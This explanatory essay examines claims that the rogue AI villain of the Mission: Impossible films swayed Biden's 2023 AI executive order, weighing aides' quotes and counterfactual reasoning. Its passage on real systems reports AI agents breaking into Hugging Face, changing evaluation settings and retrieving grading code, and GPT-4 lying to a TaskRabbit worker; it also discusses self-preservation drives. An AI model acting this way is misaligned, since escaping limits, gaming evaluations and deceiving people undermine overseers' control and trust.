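# Mission: Impossible's rogue AI villain, the Entity, and its reported influence on Biden's AI executive order

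## The films, the executive order and the claimed link between them

The Entity is the villain of two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). It is a self-aware artificial intelligence that has escaped human control, and rival governments want it for themselves. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, at the time the most comprehensive step the US government had taken on AI. The same day, an Associated Press article by Boak and O'Brien (2023), *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that he had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. Within days, several news outlets were presenting the film as a reason for the order.

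### The films

Tom Cruise has played Ethan Hunt, an agent of the fictional Impossible Missions Force, in eight *Mission: Impossible* films since 1996. In the first six, Hunt mostly fights renegade agents and terrorists. The Entity first appears in the seventh, *Dead Reckoning Part One*, which opened in the United States on July 12, 2023 (Paramount later dropped "Part One" from the title). The eighth, *The Final Reckoning*, opened on May 23, 2025, long after Biden signed the order, so only *Dead Reckoning* could have influenced it.

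Both films reached large audiences. The box-office database The Numbers lists *Mission: Impossible Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at $172.6 million in the US and Canada and $565.4 million worldwide. It lists the sequel, *Mission: Impossible—The Final Reckoning* (2025), at $197.4 million and $591.4 million. Other tallies are a few million dollars higher for each film.

A University of California, San Francisco, archive of smoking in films lists 16,472,285 domestic tickets for *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. That equals the domestic gross divided by $10.45, so it looks like an estimate based on an average ticket price. It comes to one ticket for every twenty-odd people in the United States and Canada. An unknown number of people also watched the film at home after Paramount released it on home video on October 10, 2023, twenty days before Biden signed the order. Even with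 home viewing, most people who read about Biden's film night had probably not seen the film.

The Entity is an example of a rogue AI, an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists correction. Much of what worried governments in 2023 was different, such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. When a swindler uses voice cloning, the audio version, to impersonate a grandson and get money from his grandmother, the software is doing what its user wants. A president could easily be alarmed by deepfakes and indifferent to rogue AI, or the reverse. The film makes the two harder to distinguish because the Entity also imitates voices.

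### The order

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. In *Executive Orders*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service, Richards (2021) explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. An order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it.

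The Federal Register published Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days after he signed it. Its stated aim was to govern a technology with "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril." It set out eight principles, covering safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. It also gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines and required the leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government.

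Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In a follow-up order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump later moved partway back toward oversight. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

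### The claim, and the four claims inside it

The story started with Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him and told the Associated Press that it gave the president more to worry about. In Fortune's *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Best Life's headline, *Joe Biden Issued Executive Order After "Mission: Impossible" Scared Him*, went further and attributed the claim to the White House. The political scientist Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, collected six more headlines from the same week, including the Times of London's "How Mission Impossible stoked Joe Biden's AI fears." Most readers would have concluded that the president saw the film, grew more alarmed and signed an order.

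That sequence contains at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

The first is an effect on concern, meaning that the film made Biden more worried about AI. An example is "Biden left Camp David that weekend more afraid of AI than when he arrived." This is a claim about his risk perception, which is how likely and how bad he judged the danger to be. A film can raise someone's risk perception without telling them anything true about the danger, so the claim could be true whether Biden learned something or was only frightened. The best support would be a change that other people could observe after the screening, such as new questions to his advisers or a new subject in his speeches. Evidence that he had been just as worried beforehand, and about the same things, would count heavily against it. Reed said in the same interview that Biden had seen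 fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, so those would also have to be ruled out as the cause. The strongest version of this claim is The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible*, which implies that he had not taken it seriously until then.

A bigger claim is that the film led Biden to issue the order sooner, or to issue it at all. Supporting evidence could be a deadline that moved after the screening, or a staff member's memory of the president coming back from Camp David and telling people to hurry. A schedule that the White House had fixed before the film came out would refute the claim, as would an outside event that explains the date on its own. One candidate is the international AI safety summit that Britain was hosting that same week, which Vice President Kamala Harris planned to attend.

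Another possible claim is that the film changed the order's wording, for instance that Biden's staff wrote about AI escaping human control because the president had just watched the Entity do it. The order's definition of the most dangerous models could be cited in support, since it covers those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." But a resemblance between a film and a policy is weak evidence. Researchers had been writing about AI that evades control for years, and the screenwriters and the White House staff could both have picked up the idea from them. Successive drafts would be much better evidence if they showed that the passage was added only after the screening. The claim fails if the same language appears in government papers or company commitments from before the film.

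The last claim, use in explanation, is that officials or reporters used the film to make the order vivid, whatever had caused it. The Regulatory Review's *Examining the New Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024) does this by opening with the president choosing a movie for the weekend. The claim is easy to establish because a few such articles or speeches are enough. It is also compatible with any answer to the other three, since a reporter can open with Tom Cruise because readers know who he is, even if the film had no influence on the order.

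The first three claims are loosely linked. A film would normally affect the date or wording of an order by making somebody more worried, so if Biden's concern did not change, the film lacked its most obvious way to affect either. It could still have done so through the staff, since Reed was also in the room. Even if Biden did become more worried, that would be weak evidence that the film changed the order, because people often become more worried about something and then do what they were already going to do.

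### The counterfactual test

Whether the film influenced the order's timing or content is a counterfactual question. If the only change were that Biden had watched something else, would he still have issued the same order on the same date?

The comparison depends a little on which film Biden is imagined watching instead. A fair comparison keeps the weekend, the company and the briefings before and after the same, and replaces *Dead Reckoning* with a film that isn't about dangerous machines. *Barbie*, which opened nine days after *Dead Reckoning*, would work well. *Oppenheimer* opened the same day as *Barbie* but would be a bad substitute, because a film about building the atomic bomb might also have made a president uneasy about new technology.

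The film made a difference to policy if, without it, the order would have been different, for example issued a month later or without the passage on human control. Nobody can test this directly, so one has to ask how the president's seeing the film could have changed the order, and whether there was time for it to do so.

Richards describes the usual path of an executive order, which begins with a request from the president or a proposal from an agency. An official writes a first draft, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget circulates it to the other agencies that have a stake. There are commonly at least three drafts and three rounds of comments, during which direct involvement by the president is "the exception rather than the rule." Justice Department lawyers then review the text before the president signs it. Presidents sometimes skip this procedure, even for important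 orders. If Biden's staff followed it, the film could have influenced the order mainly through an instruction from Biden at the start or a change he requested near the end. A late change was at least possible, since Boak and O'Brien report that Biden met his aides on the Thursday before the signing to review and finalize the order, and that the 30-minute meeting ran to 70 minutes. They do not report that any wording changed.

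Hagy and Jones note that it is unclear when Biden saw the film. He signed the order 110 days after it opened. If he watched it in July, there were more than three months for it to influence the order; if he watched it in late October, there were only a few days, and an order of that size would have been nearly finished by then. The film cannot have influenced anything the White House drafted, promised or scheduled before it opened on July 12, 2023, unless the studio sent Biden an early copy, which neither news story suggests.

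The test has a weakness in cases of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose that hearing a cloned voice would have been enough to make Biden push his staff, and that watching the Entity would also have been enough. Without either one, the order would still have appeared on October 30, so by the test neither made any difference, even though something plainly alarmed Biden. A film can therefore fail the test and still have been one of the things that worried him. But failing the test does rule out the stronger claim in the headlines, that the country got the order because the president had seen the film.

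## What the Entity is and does in the two films

The Entity's story spans both films, but its doomsday cult and nuclear countdown appear only in the sequel, so neither can have alarmed Biden at Camp David.

### From the submarine to the drive

*Dead Reckoning* opens aboard the Sevastopol, a Russian stealth submarine on its first mission in the Bering Sea. The Entity, inside the submarine's computer system, feeds the crew false readings, and they fire a torpedo at an enemy vessel that does not exist. The torpedo turns around and sinks the Sevastopol, killing everyone aboard. After the sinking, the Entity is loose in the world's networks, but the film does not explain how it got there from the sunken submarine.

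Later, the heads of several American intelligence agencies brief Denlinger, the Director of National Intelligence. The Entity has broken into every major intelligence database on Earth and then withdrawn. Looper's *Who Is 'The Entity'?* takes this as an announcement to governments that the Entity could dismantle them whenever it liked. One official tells Denlinger that the Entity "has since become sentient." Another, in MovieQuotesandMore's transcript, warns that it can "beguile, blackmail, bribe, or be anyone it wants." The agencies no longer trust their own files, and rooms full of typists are copying them onto paper.

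The rest of the film is a chase after a two-part key that opens a chamber in the wreck holding the Entity's original source code. Whoever has the code can control the Entity or destroy it. For most of the film, Hunt knows that everybody wants the key but not what it opens.

At Abu Dhabi airport, Ethan Hunt's teammate Benji Dunn finds a device that looks like a nuclear bomb. It asks him questions while he tries to disarm it. Benji says he isn't afraid of death, and the device rejects the answer as a lie. Luther Stickell, the team's other technician, realizes that the questions are a psychometric test and that every answer tells the Entity more about Benji.

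The Entity hardly ever speaks. Gabriel, a killer from Hunt's past, talks and murders on its behalf. Flicks' *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* contrasts this arrangement with HAL, the talking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The exception comes in Venice, after Gabriel announces that one of two women close to Hunt will die that night. As Hunt runs to help them, the Entity takes over the team's radio link, imitates Benji's voice and directs Hunt into an ambush. Gabriel kills Ilsa Faust, a former British agent and Hunt's closest ally.

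*The Final Reckoning* starts two months later. By then the public knows about the Entity, and governments are declaring martial law. The *Mission: Impossible* fan wiki describes "acolytes" who believe that the AI will rebuild civilization after an apocalypse. Some of them hold military posts, and one tries to murder Hunt aboard an American submarine. Gabriel has fallen out of favor for losing the key. Hunt uses Gabriel's device to contact the Entity, which shows him visions of a nuclear war. The Entity will control every nuclear arsenal within four days, and it demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa where it can survive the war.

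The Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals country by country and leaves the American one for last. President Erika Sloane's advisers want her to strike first at every country that has lost control of its weapons, and to sacrifice an American city as well. She refuses and orders the American weapons offline, but the Entity takes control of them anyway. It delays the launch only until its safety in the bunker is assured.

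Luther has meanwhile written a "poison pill," a malicious program that works only when combined with the original source code. Hunt dives to the wreck for the code, takes the poison pill from Gabriel in a fight between two biplanes, and combines the two in mid-air. The Entity moves into a portable drive, which it has mistaken for the bunker's servers. Grace, a pickpocket who has joined the team, has a few hundredths of a second to pull the drive out, and she succeeds. At the end of the film, she gives Hunt the drive in London with the Entity trapped inside.

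### Who built it

The United States made the Entity, but the first film reveals this only in its final act, when Denlinger tells Gabriel on a train that it began as an American cyber weapon. Its job was to sabotage the Sevastopol, a Russian submarine, as a test of what it could do, and it went rogue. The opening leads viewers to suspect Russia because the Entity first appears on the submarine and the American officials seem baffled by it.

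In the sequel, Gabriel tells Hunt that the Rabbit's Foot, an object Hunt stole from a Shanghai laboratory in *Mission: Impossible III* (2006), was an early form of the Entity. According to ComingSoon's *The Rabbit's Foot & Entity Twist in Mission: Impossible 8 Explained*, a Chinese lab developed the prototype, and American intelligence enhanced it after Hunt delivered it to his own agency. Lyvie Scott writes in *Final Reckoning's Wild Twist Just Retconned A Polarizing Mission: Impossible Movie* that the object contained source code that the scientists studying it lacked the resources to crack. In both accounts the Americans turned it into the Entity, but it is unclear whether the Chinese scientists wrote the code or only obtained it.

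In the film Biden watched, an American agency built the weapon and lost control of it, and almost none of its officials still knew where it came from. A president could reasonably find this more uncomfortable than a story about a Russian weapon.

### What it wants, and why governments want it

In the first film, nobody knows what the Entity wants. "Whatever its ultimate goal is, we're powerless to stop it," one agency head says. It is after the world's intelligence networks, and through them what another calls "the very truth as we know it," but these seem to be means to some other end. SlashFilm's *Dead Reckoning's Big Bad Is A Different (And Timely) Kind Of Adversary* doubts that it wants world domination.

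Self-preservation is the only motive the film supports well. Luther works out that the Entity has foreseen a future in which Hunt destroys it, "and it's afraid." That would explain why it goes to such trouble to kill or manipulate one man while ignoring armies, and it would also explain the bunker in the sequel. But self-preservation doesn't explain why the Entity wants a nuclear war, since a war threatens the machines it runs on and the people who supply them with electricity. The acolytes' belief in a rebuilt civilization is the nearest thing to a reason, though they may be wrong about the Entity they worship.

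Some of this vagueness probably comes from how the films were made. While editing the sequel, McQuarrie, who directed and co-wrote both films, found that characters were discussing the Entity before the audience knew what it was, so he added a new opening to explain it. ScreenCrush reports that he shot Hunt's confrontation with the Entity, in which it reveals its plan, two days before finishing the edit. The films are therefore unlikely to contain a carefully worked-out theory of the machine's motivation.

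The governments' motives are clearer. When Denlinger talks of stopping the Entity, CIA director Eugene Kittridge corrects him: "You don't want to kill it, sir. You want to control it." Kittridge expects a world war over energy, drinkable water and breathable air. He tells Hunt that "whoever controls the Entity controls the truth," and that its owner could define right and wrong for centuries. Denlinger wants to ally with the Entity, purge his own government and found a superstate, but he dies shortly after making the offer.

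There is a respectable strategic argument for trying to control the Entity. If it can be owned, a country that destroys its only chance of owning it is trusting every rival to do the same. Each government most wants the Entity for itself but would rather see it destroyed than in a rival's hands, so each sends agents after the key. Hunt objects that nobody will own it. Events in the first film mostly support him, since the one official who tries to bargain with the Entity is stabbed. The disagreement lasts to the end of the sequel. Sloane's security cabinet opposes Hunt's plan to destroy the Entity, and Kittridge is still demanding the source code at gunpoint while a nuclear bomb counts down in the next room.

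Michigan Public's review (2023) described the US government as wanting to control both the Entity and "the new world order to come." So a viewer could leave *Dead Reckoning* worried either that AI will escape its owners' control or that someone will succeed in controlling it.

### Where the filmmakers got the idea

McQuarrie has given two accounts of the Entity's origin that look inconsistent. SlashFilm's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission: Impossible 7 – Dead Reckoning's AI Bad Guy To The Cold War* quotes him telling Collider that the earliest conversations were in "2018/2019." The series had already used nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and he and Cruise were looking for a new one. He gave much the same account in an Associated Press interview carried by Sentinel Colorado, saying that the original *Top Gun* had drawn on Cold War anxiety and that in 2019 he asked Cruise what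 anxiety audiences were now bringing to the cinema.

On the podcast Script Apart, however, he said that "the Entity didn't exist as the Entity when the story began." Dark Horizons' *Hoult's Exit Changed Up "Dead Reckoning"* links the Entity's invention to a cast change. Nicholas Hoult, then 31, was going to play the villain until the pandemic shut down production. Esai Morales, who is close to Cruise in age, replaced him in May 2020, which let the writers give the villain a history with Hunt. The Entity came into the story after that.

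The two accounts fit together if the subject came first and the character later. In 2018 and 2019, McQuarrie and Cruise were discussing technology as a threat. McQuarrie described the subject as "information technology, and what, now, everyone is talking about is AI," which suggests he may have been using a 2023 label for a looser idea. Gizmodo's *Christopher McQuarrie Talks Dead Readoning's Timely Villain* adds that they hesitated at first because he thought the idea would have been "too intellectual" for most people a few years earlier. The self-aware program with a human spokesman dates from 2020 or after. Dark Horizons reports that the Entity was absent "when filming began," which must refer to the abandoned start in Venice in February 2020, because the cameras did not roll until that September. Even then the script was probably unfinished, since McQuarrie likes to write these films while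 shooting them.

Filming ended in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Entity was not a response to chatbots or to the policy debate that followed them. McQuarrie told the Associated Press that the filmmakers had not anticipated how far anxiety about AI would accelerate. His co-writer Erik Jendresen said in Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7* that they had been "quite blessed" to land in the middle of the zeitgeist.

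### Its abilities beside real systems

Voice imitation is the most realistic thing the Entity does, and it was already possible when McQuarrie was shooting the Venice scene. In 2019 criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded a British energy company to transfer about €220,000. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent roughly $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Voice software can now hold a live conversation in a cloned voice. The remaining difference is that both frauds were run by people who chose the victim and wanted the money, while the Entity picks its own target.

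The best comparison for intrusion into networks is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, were communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot," and California sued the company over it in November.

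This is much closer to the Entity than anything that existed when the film came out. The agents cooperated in large numbers, against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Looper points out that the Entity is also a network of AIs working as one, which sounded like one of the sillier details in 2023.

Still, METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents got into one outside company and some of their own developer's machines, whereas the Entity gets into every major intelligence database in the world and leaves without anyone being able to follow it.

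The Entity also has no physical location. Denlinger calls it an enemy that is "everywhere, and nowhere, and has no center." A real large AI model runs on racks of specialized chips that somebody owns, powers and can switch off. An escaped copy would have to find or steal similar machines and keep paying for them or hiding on them. The sequel is more realistic on this point than the first film, because in the sequel the Entity needs a particular building in South Africa to survive.

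The source code is a weaker part of the plot. Most of what an AI has learned is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and each copy has its own set. Recovering an old version from a shipwreck would tell investigators something about where the escaped one started, but it wouldn't let them control it.

The films show falsified information on two scales, and the smaller is plausible. The trick that sinks the Sevastopol resembles one used by Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet replayed recordings of normal readings to the operators while the centrifuges tore themselves apart. It also spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with its target. Security researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet is therefore a real precedent for a state cyber weapon that deceives its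 victims and spreads where its makers didn't send it, though it contained no AI and had no goals of its own.

The Entity's large-scale deception, in which it rewrites the truth for everyone, has no real-world counterpart. SlashFilm's *How Mission: Impossible — The Final Reckoning Changed After The Seventh Movie Flopped* describes the Entity as changing "the very concepts of reality and truth" online. People can use AI to flood a website with fakes, but to change every record of an event, a machine would need to be inside thousands of unrelated systems at once, including ones that keep offline backups, and to keep all the forgeries consistent. Paper copies like those the typists make in the first film would be a sensible defense.

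The Entity's predictions go furthest beyond the evidence, at least in *Dead Reckoning*, where Gabriel treats them as scripture ("It is written"). Real systems can predict individuals to some extent. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions on each person's behalf. It matched their answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

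That is impressive, but survey answers are much easier to predict than what somebody will do next in a crisis. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, had 160 teams predict things such as school grades and evictions from years of detailed data on thousands of families. The best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. Modern models might do better, but Gabriel relies on forecasts that chain many choices together, so errors add up. If the Entity could predict each choice with 90% accuracy, a plan that depended on ten of them in a row would succeed about 35% of the time. The Entity's record in the film is mixed. Luther believes that it is counting on Hunt either to die on the train or to kill Gabriel there, and Hunt does neither.

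The Entity's use of human agents has a modest real precedent. In tests before GPT-4's release in March 2023, evaluators had the model hire a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The evaluators helped it a good deal. Recruiting a devoted assassin is harder, though some users form strong attachments to chatbots, and I think an AI with a few loyal human helpers is much more likely than an AI with missiles.

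The Entity's control of nuclear weapons has no real counterpart, and governments are trying to keep it that way. Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear control systems are also old, separate from each other and partly cut off from outside networks. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of them until 2019. Isolated systems can still be attacked, as Stuxnet showed when it reached an isolated plant on removable drives. But to take over the arsenals of every nuclear power in four days, an AI would have to solve a different problem for each country without anyone noticing a failure.

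The start of the first film shows a more believable danger, in which the captain, not the Entity, fires because he trusts his instruments. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system that nobody had hacked reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

The officials in the film treat the Entity becoming self-aware as the moment when everything went wrong. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) checked the AI systems of the time against several scientific theories of consciousness. It found no strong candidates for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barriers to building one. Its list of systems is now three years old, and the question is still open. Whether an AI is conscious matters less to safety than the film implies, because an agent can pursue a goal, hide what it is doing and break into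 a computer either way. Nobody needed to settle whether the Hugging Face agents were conscious before deciding that they were a problem.

### The argument over machines of this kind

AI researchers were arguing about whether a machine would behave like the Entity long before McQuarrie thought of it. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave the best-known argument that it might. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you continue to exist, have more resources and stop people from changing your goal. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took care to prevent it, even if they had only asked it to play chess. On this view, the Entity's fear of Hunt doesn't require consciousness, only some goal that Hunt would stop it from achieving by destroying it.

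Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued against this sort of worry in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, but that machines did not evolve under the same pressure, so intelligence alone gives them no reason to want power. Zador and LeCun thought people using AI as a weapon was the more serious danger, which is the threat in Kittridge and Denlinger's part of the plot.

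The Hugging Face breach somewhat supports Omohundro's view. The agents had no evolved appetites, yet they went far outside their limits to get information useful for their task. The breach doesn't support the idea that such systems naturally want to rule. It was also a single incident in a test of hacking ability, where breaking in was more or less the subject, so it can't settle how systems behave elsewhere.

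The Entity's malice sets it apart from what either side describes. It taunts Benji with his own name and arranges for Hunt's friends to die in front of him. Looper observes that the film treats it "more like a demon or an evil god than a machine." Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that the danger is a machine that is indifferent to people and has a use for the atoms they are made of. Such indifference is hard to film, so the Entity is given a sadistic henchman with a knife.

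McQuarrie told Empire that "really experienced experts," whom he has not named, had advised him that the only way to combat AI now is with AI, and that it is never going away, according to Gizmodo's *Ethan Hunt Doesn't Die in the New 'Mission Impossible,' But They Considered It*. This is why the sequel ends with the Entity in a drive, since he said destroying it would not stop somebody else from making another. The advice fairly describes how defenders use AI against hackers, but it is contestable as a forecast because governments can still restrict who trains the largest models and on what chips.

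## What the aides said, and how news outlets retold it

The news stories about Biden's film night go back to two paragraphs in the Associated Press article of October 30, 2023, and to one official, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed. None quotes anyone else who was at Camp David that weekend. Other aides told reporters that Biden had taken up AI because of a laptop demonstration, a new chief of staff and a former president.

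### The Associated Press article

Boak and O'Brien's article came out in at least two versions on the day of the signing. Fortune published the first at 6:11 a.m. By the evening PBS was carrying a revised version, Boak and O'Brien (2023), *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*. The morning version has 24 paragraphs, mostly about the order's contents, other governments' plans, and pressure on the White House from labor and civil rights groups.

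Eight paragraphs in the middle describe how Biden prepared. They start with the long Oval Office review on the Thursday before the signing, in a week when the White House was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the choice of a new House speaker. They then cover the preceding months, when Biden's science advisory council discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. Biden also questioned technology executives and civil society advocates about what the software could do. Reed said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, bad poetry, and software that could turn three seconds of a person's voice into an entire fake conversation. He said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone."

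The article's next paragraph matters most for judging the film's influence, although it doesn't mention the film. Boak and O'Brien write that the prospect of convincing fakes "led the president to prioritize the labeling and watermarking" of AI output. Biden also wanted to stop scammers from calling older Americans in a relative's cloned voice. This is the only paragraph in which they trace a particular part of the order to something that had worried him.

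Two more paragraphs come before the film. One describes a June meeting at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, where Biden tells a group of advocates, "Take as long as you need." In the other, scientists show him the good side of AI, with a Nobel-winning physicist talking about the origins of the universe and another scientist modeling floods. Biden doesn't go to Camp David until the sixteenth paragraph. Boak and O'Brien present the film, which he had put on to relax, as an example of how AI was "seemingly inescapable" for him.

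The evening version leaves out the three paragraphs that separated Reed's remark about cloned voices from the film. Without them, the story moves from fake pictures to fake voices to a machine that drowns a submarine crew, and it reads as a single account of rising alarm. The cut was probably ordinary editing, since the evening version adds material from the signing. But a writer who relied on that version would not have seen the evidence that fakes had shaped a provision of the order.

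Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." This is the article's closest thing to evidence that something made the order come sooner, but Zients didn't connect it with Camp David. Boak and O'Brien attribute Biden's urgency to his belief that the government had been late to deal with the risks of social media.

The article also cites an official who briefed reporters by phone that Sunday on condition of anonymity, and it reports only this official's comments on the order's deadlines. Of the three officials who contributed to the article, one talked about the film.

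### What Reed's sentence commits him to

Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI," he "saw plenty more to worry about." Strictly, the two halves of the sentence don't match. The full counterfactual would be something like "if he hadn't been worried before, he would have been afterward," which assumes Biden was already worried. Reed instead ended by describing what was on the screen. Read literally, he said that the film contains a lot to worry about, which is true for everyone who has seen it.

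People don't talk that strictly, and most listeners would take Reed's remark as a half-joking way of saying that Biden was already worried about AI and the film made him more so. On this reading, Reed did claim that the film had a modest effect on Biden's concern. Neither reading implies that the worry began with the film.

Reed also gave no details that would let someone check the claim. He described Biden's state of mind without giving a date or any behavior that would reveal it, such as something Biden said during or after the film or asked an adviser the next week. He didn't say the film led to any decision. Boak and O'Brien don't print the question Reed was answering, either. If a reporter asked whether the film frightened the president, Reed's sentence may be little more than polite agreement, but if he brought up the film himself, he probably thought it had made an impression.

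Drezner, the political scientist who collected the headlines, thought the quotations suggested that the deepfakes had affected Biden more and the film had affected Reed more. This is speculative, as he acknowledged, but it fits the wording. Reed described Biden as "alarmed" by the real software and only as having "seen" things in the film.

### Reed as a witness

Reed is a good witness in several ways. He was in the room, he spoke under his own name, and he knew the policy well. Tech Policy Press, for which he has since written, says he oversaw national AI policy for Biden. Three months after the signing, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that he was convening the White House AI Council, a group of top officials from across the federal agencies. He is one of the few people who would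 have noticed if a film had changed a provision of the order.

Reed was also promoting the order on the day it came out. Biden was 80, and his staff had an obvious interest in presenting him as curious, energetic and familiar with new technology. The accounts of the extended meeting, the "take as long as you need" remark and the film night all support that image. This is a reason to discount the "plenty more to worry about" remark a little, but it gives little reason to suspect that Reed exaggerated the film's influence on the policy, because an administration that had consulted scientists and executives for months gained nothing by suggesting that a film had decided it. If the film really had triggered the order and Reed was embarrassed by that, he would more likely have kept quiet about it than played it down.

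Two of the details Reed gave match other people's accounts. One is the picture of the dog. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later described showing Biden an AI image generator. According to Quartz, it produced a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the Oval Office desk.

Biden himself described voice cloning at the signing. *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night* (Kilander, 2023) quotes him telling the audience that fraudsters could take a three-second recording of your voice and make an imitation "good enough to fool your family, or you." He said he had watched a deepfake of himself "on a couple of occasions" and had asked, "When the hell did I say that?" The audience laughed. Reed and Biden both gave the figure of three seconds, probably because they had heard it in the same briefing, so their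 accounts are not quite independent. Still, Biden's swearing and his "Take a look at it" don't sound like a speechwriter's work.

The speech, the best public evidence of what was on Biden's mind when he signed the order, points to software that impersonates people. Kilander reports no mention of the film in it. This is weak evidence against the film's influence, since Biden was telling a friendly audience a funny story about being startled by AI and could easily have added one about the film. But the actors' union was on strike at the time, partly over AI, and a Democratic president might have hesitated to promote a studio's blockbuster.

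One outlet, India's The Sentinel, attributed the connection to Biden himself. *'Mission Impossible Dead Reckoning' sparked Joe Biden's concerns about AI* reports that he called the film "a contributing factor in his decision." The article then turns immediately to Reed, and the quotation looks like a garbled version of Reed's remark.

Biden had talked about the dangers of AI before the film opened. When a reporter asked him on April 4, 2023, whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be," according to the official transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*. A month later he told technology executives at the White House that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger," as Fortune (2023) reported. His stronger wording in May may not reflect a change of mind, since politicians choose their words for the occasion. But the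 shift was in the same direction as the one that headlines later credited to the film, and it came at least two months before *Dead Reckoning* reached cinemas.

### Other explanations from inside the White House

Prabhakar's demonstration is the main alternative to the film as an account of how Biden discovered AI. Steven Levy told the story in his interview with her for Wired in May 2024, and the newsletter Ben's Bites reprinted the opening. In March 2023, Prabhakar carried a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden ChatGPT, then four months old. Biden had recently presented the New Jersey singer Bruce Springsteen with a National Medal of Arts, and Quartz reports that this inspired his first prompt, about a court case in which Delaware, Biden's own state, faced New Jersey. Biden and Prabhakar asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, and its answer began "OK, kiddo." They then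 had it write a Supreme Court brief, which Prabhakar remembered as "very formal legal analysis." They also asked for a song, which may be the source of Reed's remark about bad poetry.

TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), a profile for its list of the most influential people in AI, quotes her recollection of Biden's reaction: he "immediately went to, 'How was it gonna get used?'" The profile suggests the order might not have happened without her.

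Prabhakar's account is better evidence than the film story. It gives a month, a place, a list of what Biden looked at and a question he asked, and she was reporting what she saw and heard rather than what she supposed he felt. Reed's account from the previous October matches hers on the dog. TIME's claim that the order depended on her is less well supported. A magazine writing about influential people has an incentive to present them as influential, and TIME offers no more proof for its claim than Fortune did for the same claim about the film.

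In November 2023, Business Insider ran a headline saying that a *Mission: Impossible* villain had deepened Biden's AI worries. Six months later, Varanasi (2024) wrote there that Biden "tried out ChatGPT" in the spring and that "a few months later, he signed sweeping legislation," though an executive order is not legislation. Both stories describe a striking experience followed some time later by the signing, and leave the reader to infer that one led to the other. Either experience might have mattered, but the sequence alone can't show it, since anything that happened to Biden that spring or summer also came before the signing.

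Aides also cited other influences. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*, an ABC News report from the week of the signing, cited aides who said the former president had assisted Biden's team and met with industry leaders. In a report from around the middle of 2023, carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ, several people familiar with the White House's work gave some of the credit to Zients, who had a background in the technology industry and had arrived in February, just as ChatGPT was becoming popular. In the same report, Prabhakar called AI "a matter of great urgency" and said people were "moving faster than they normally do."

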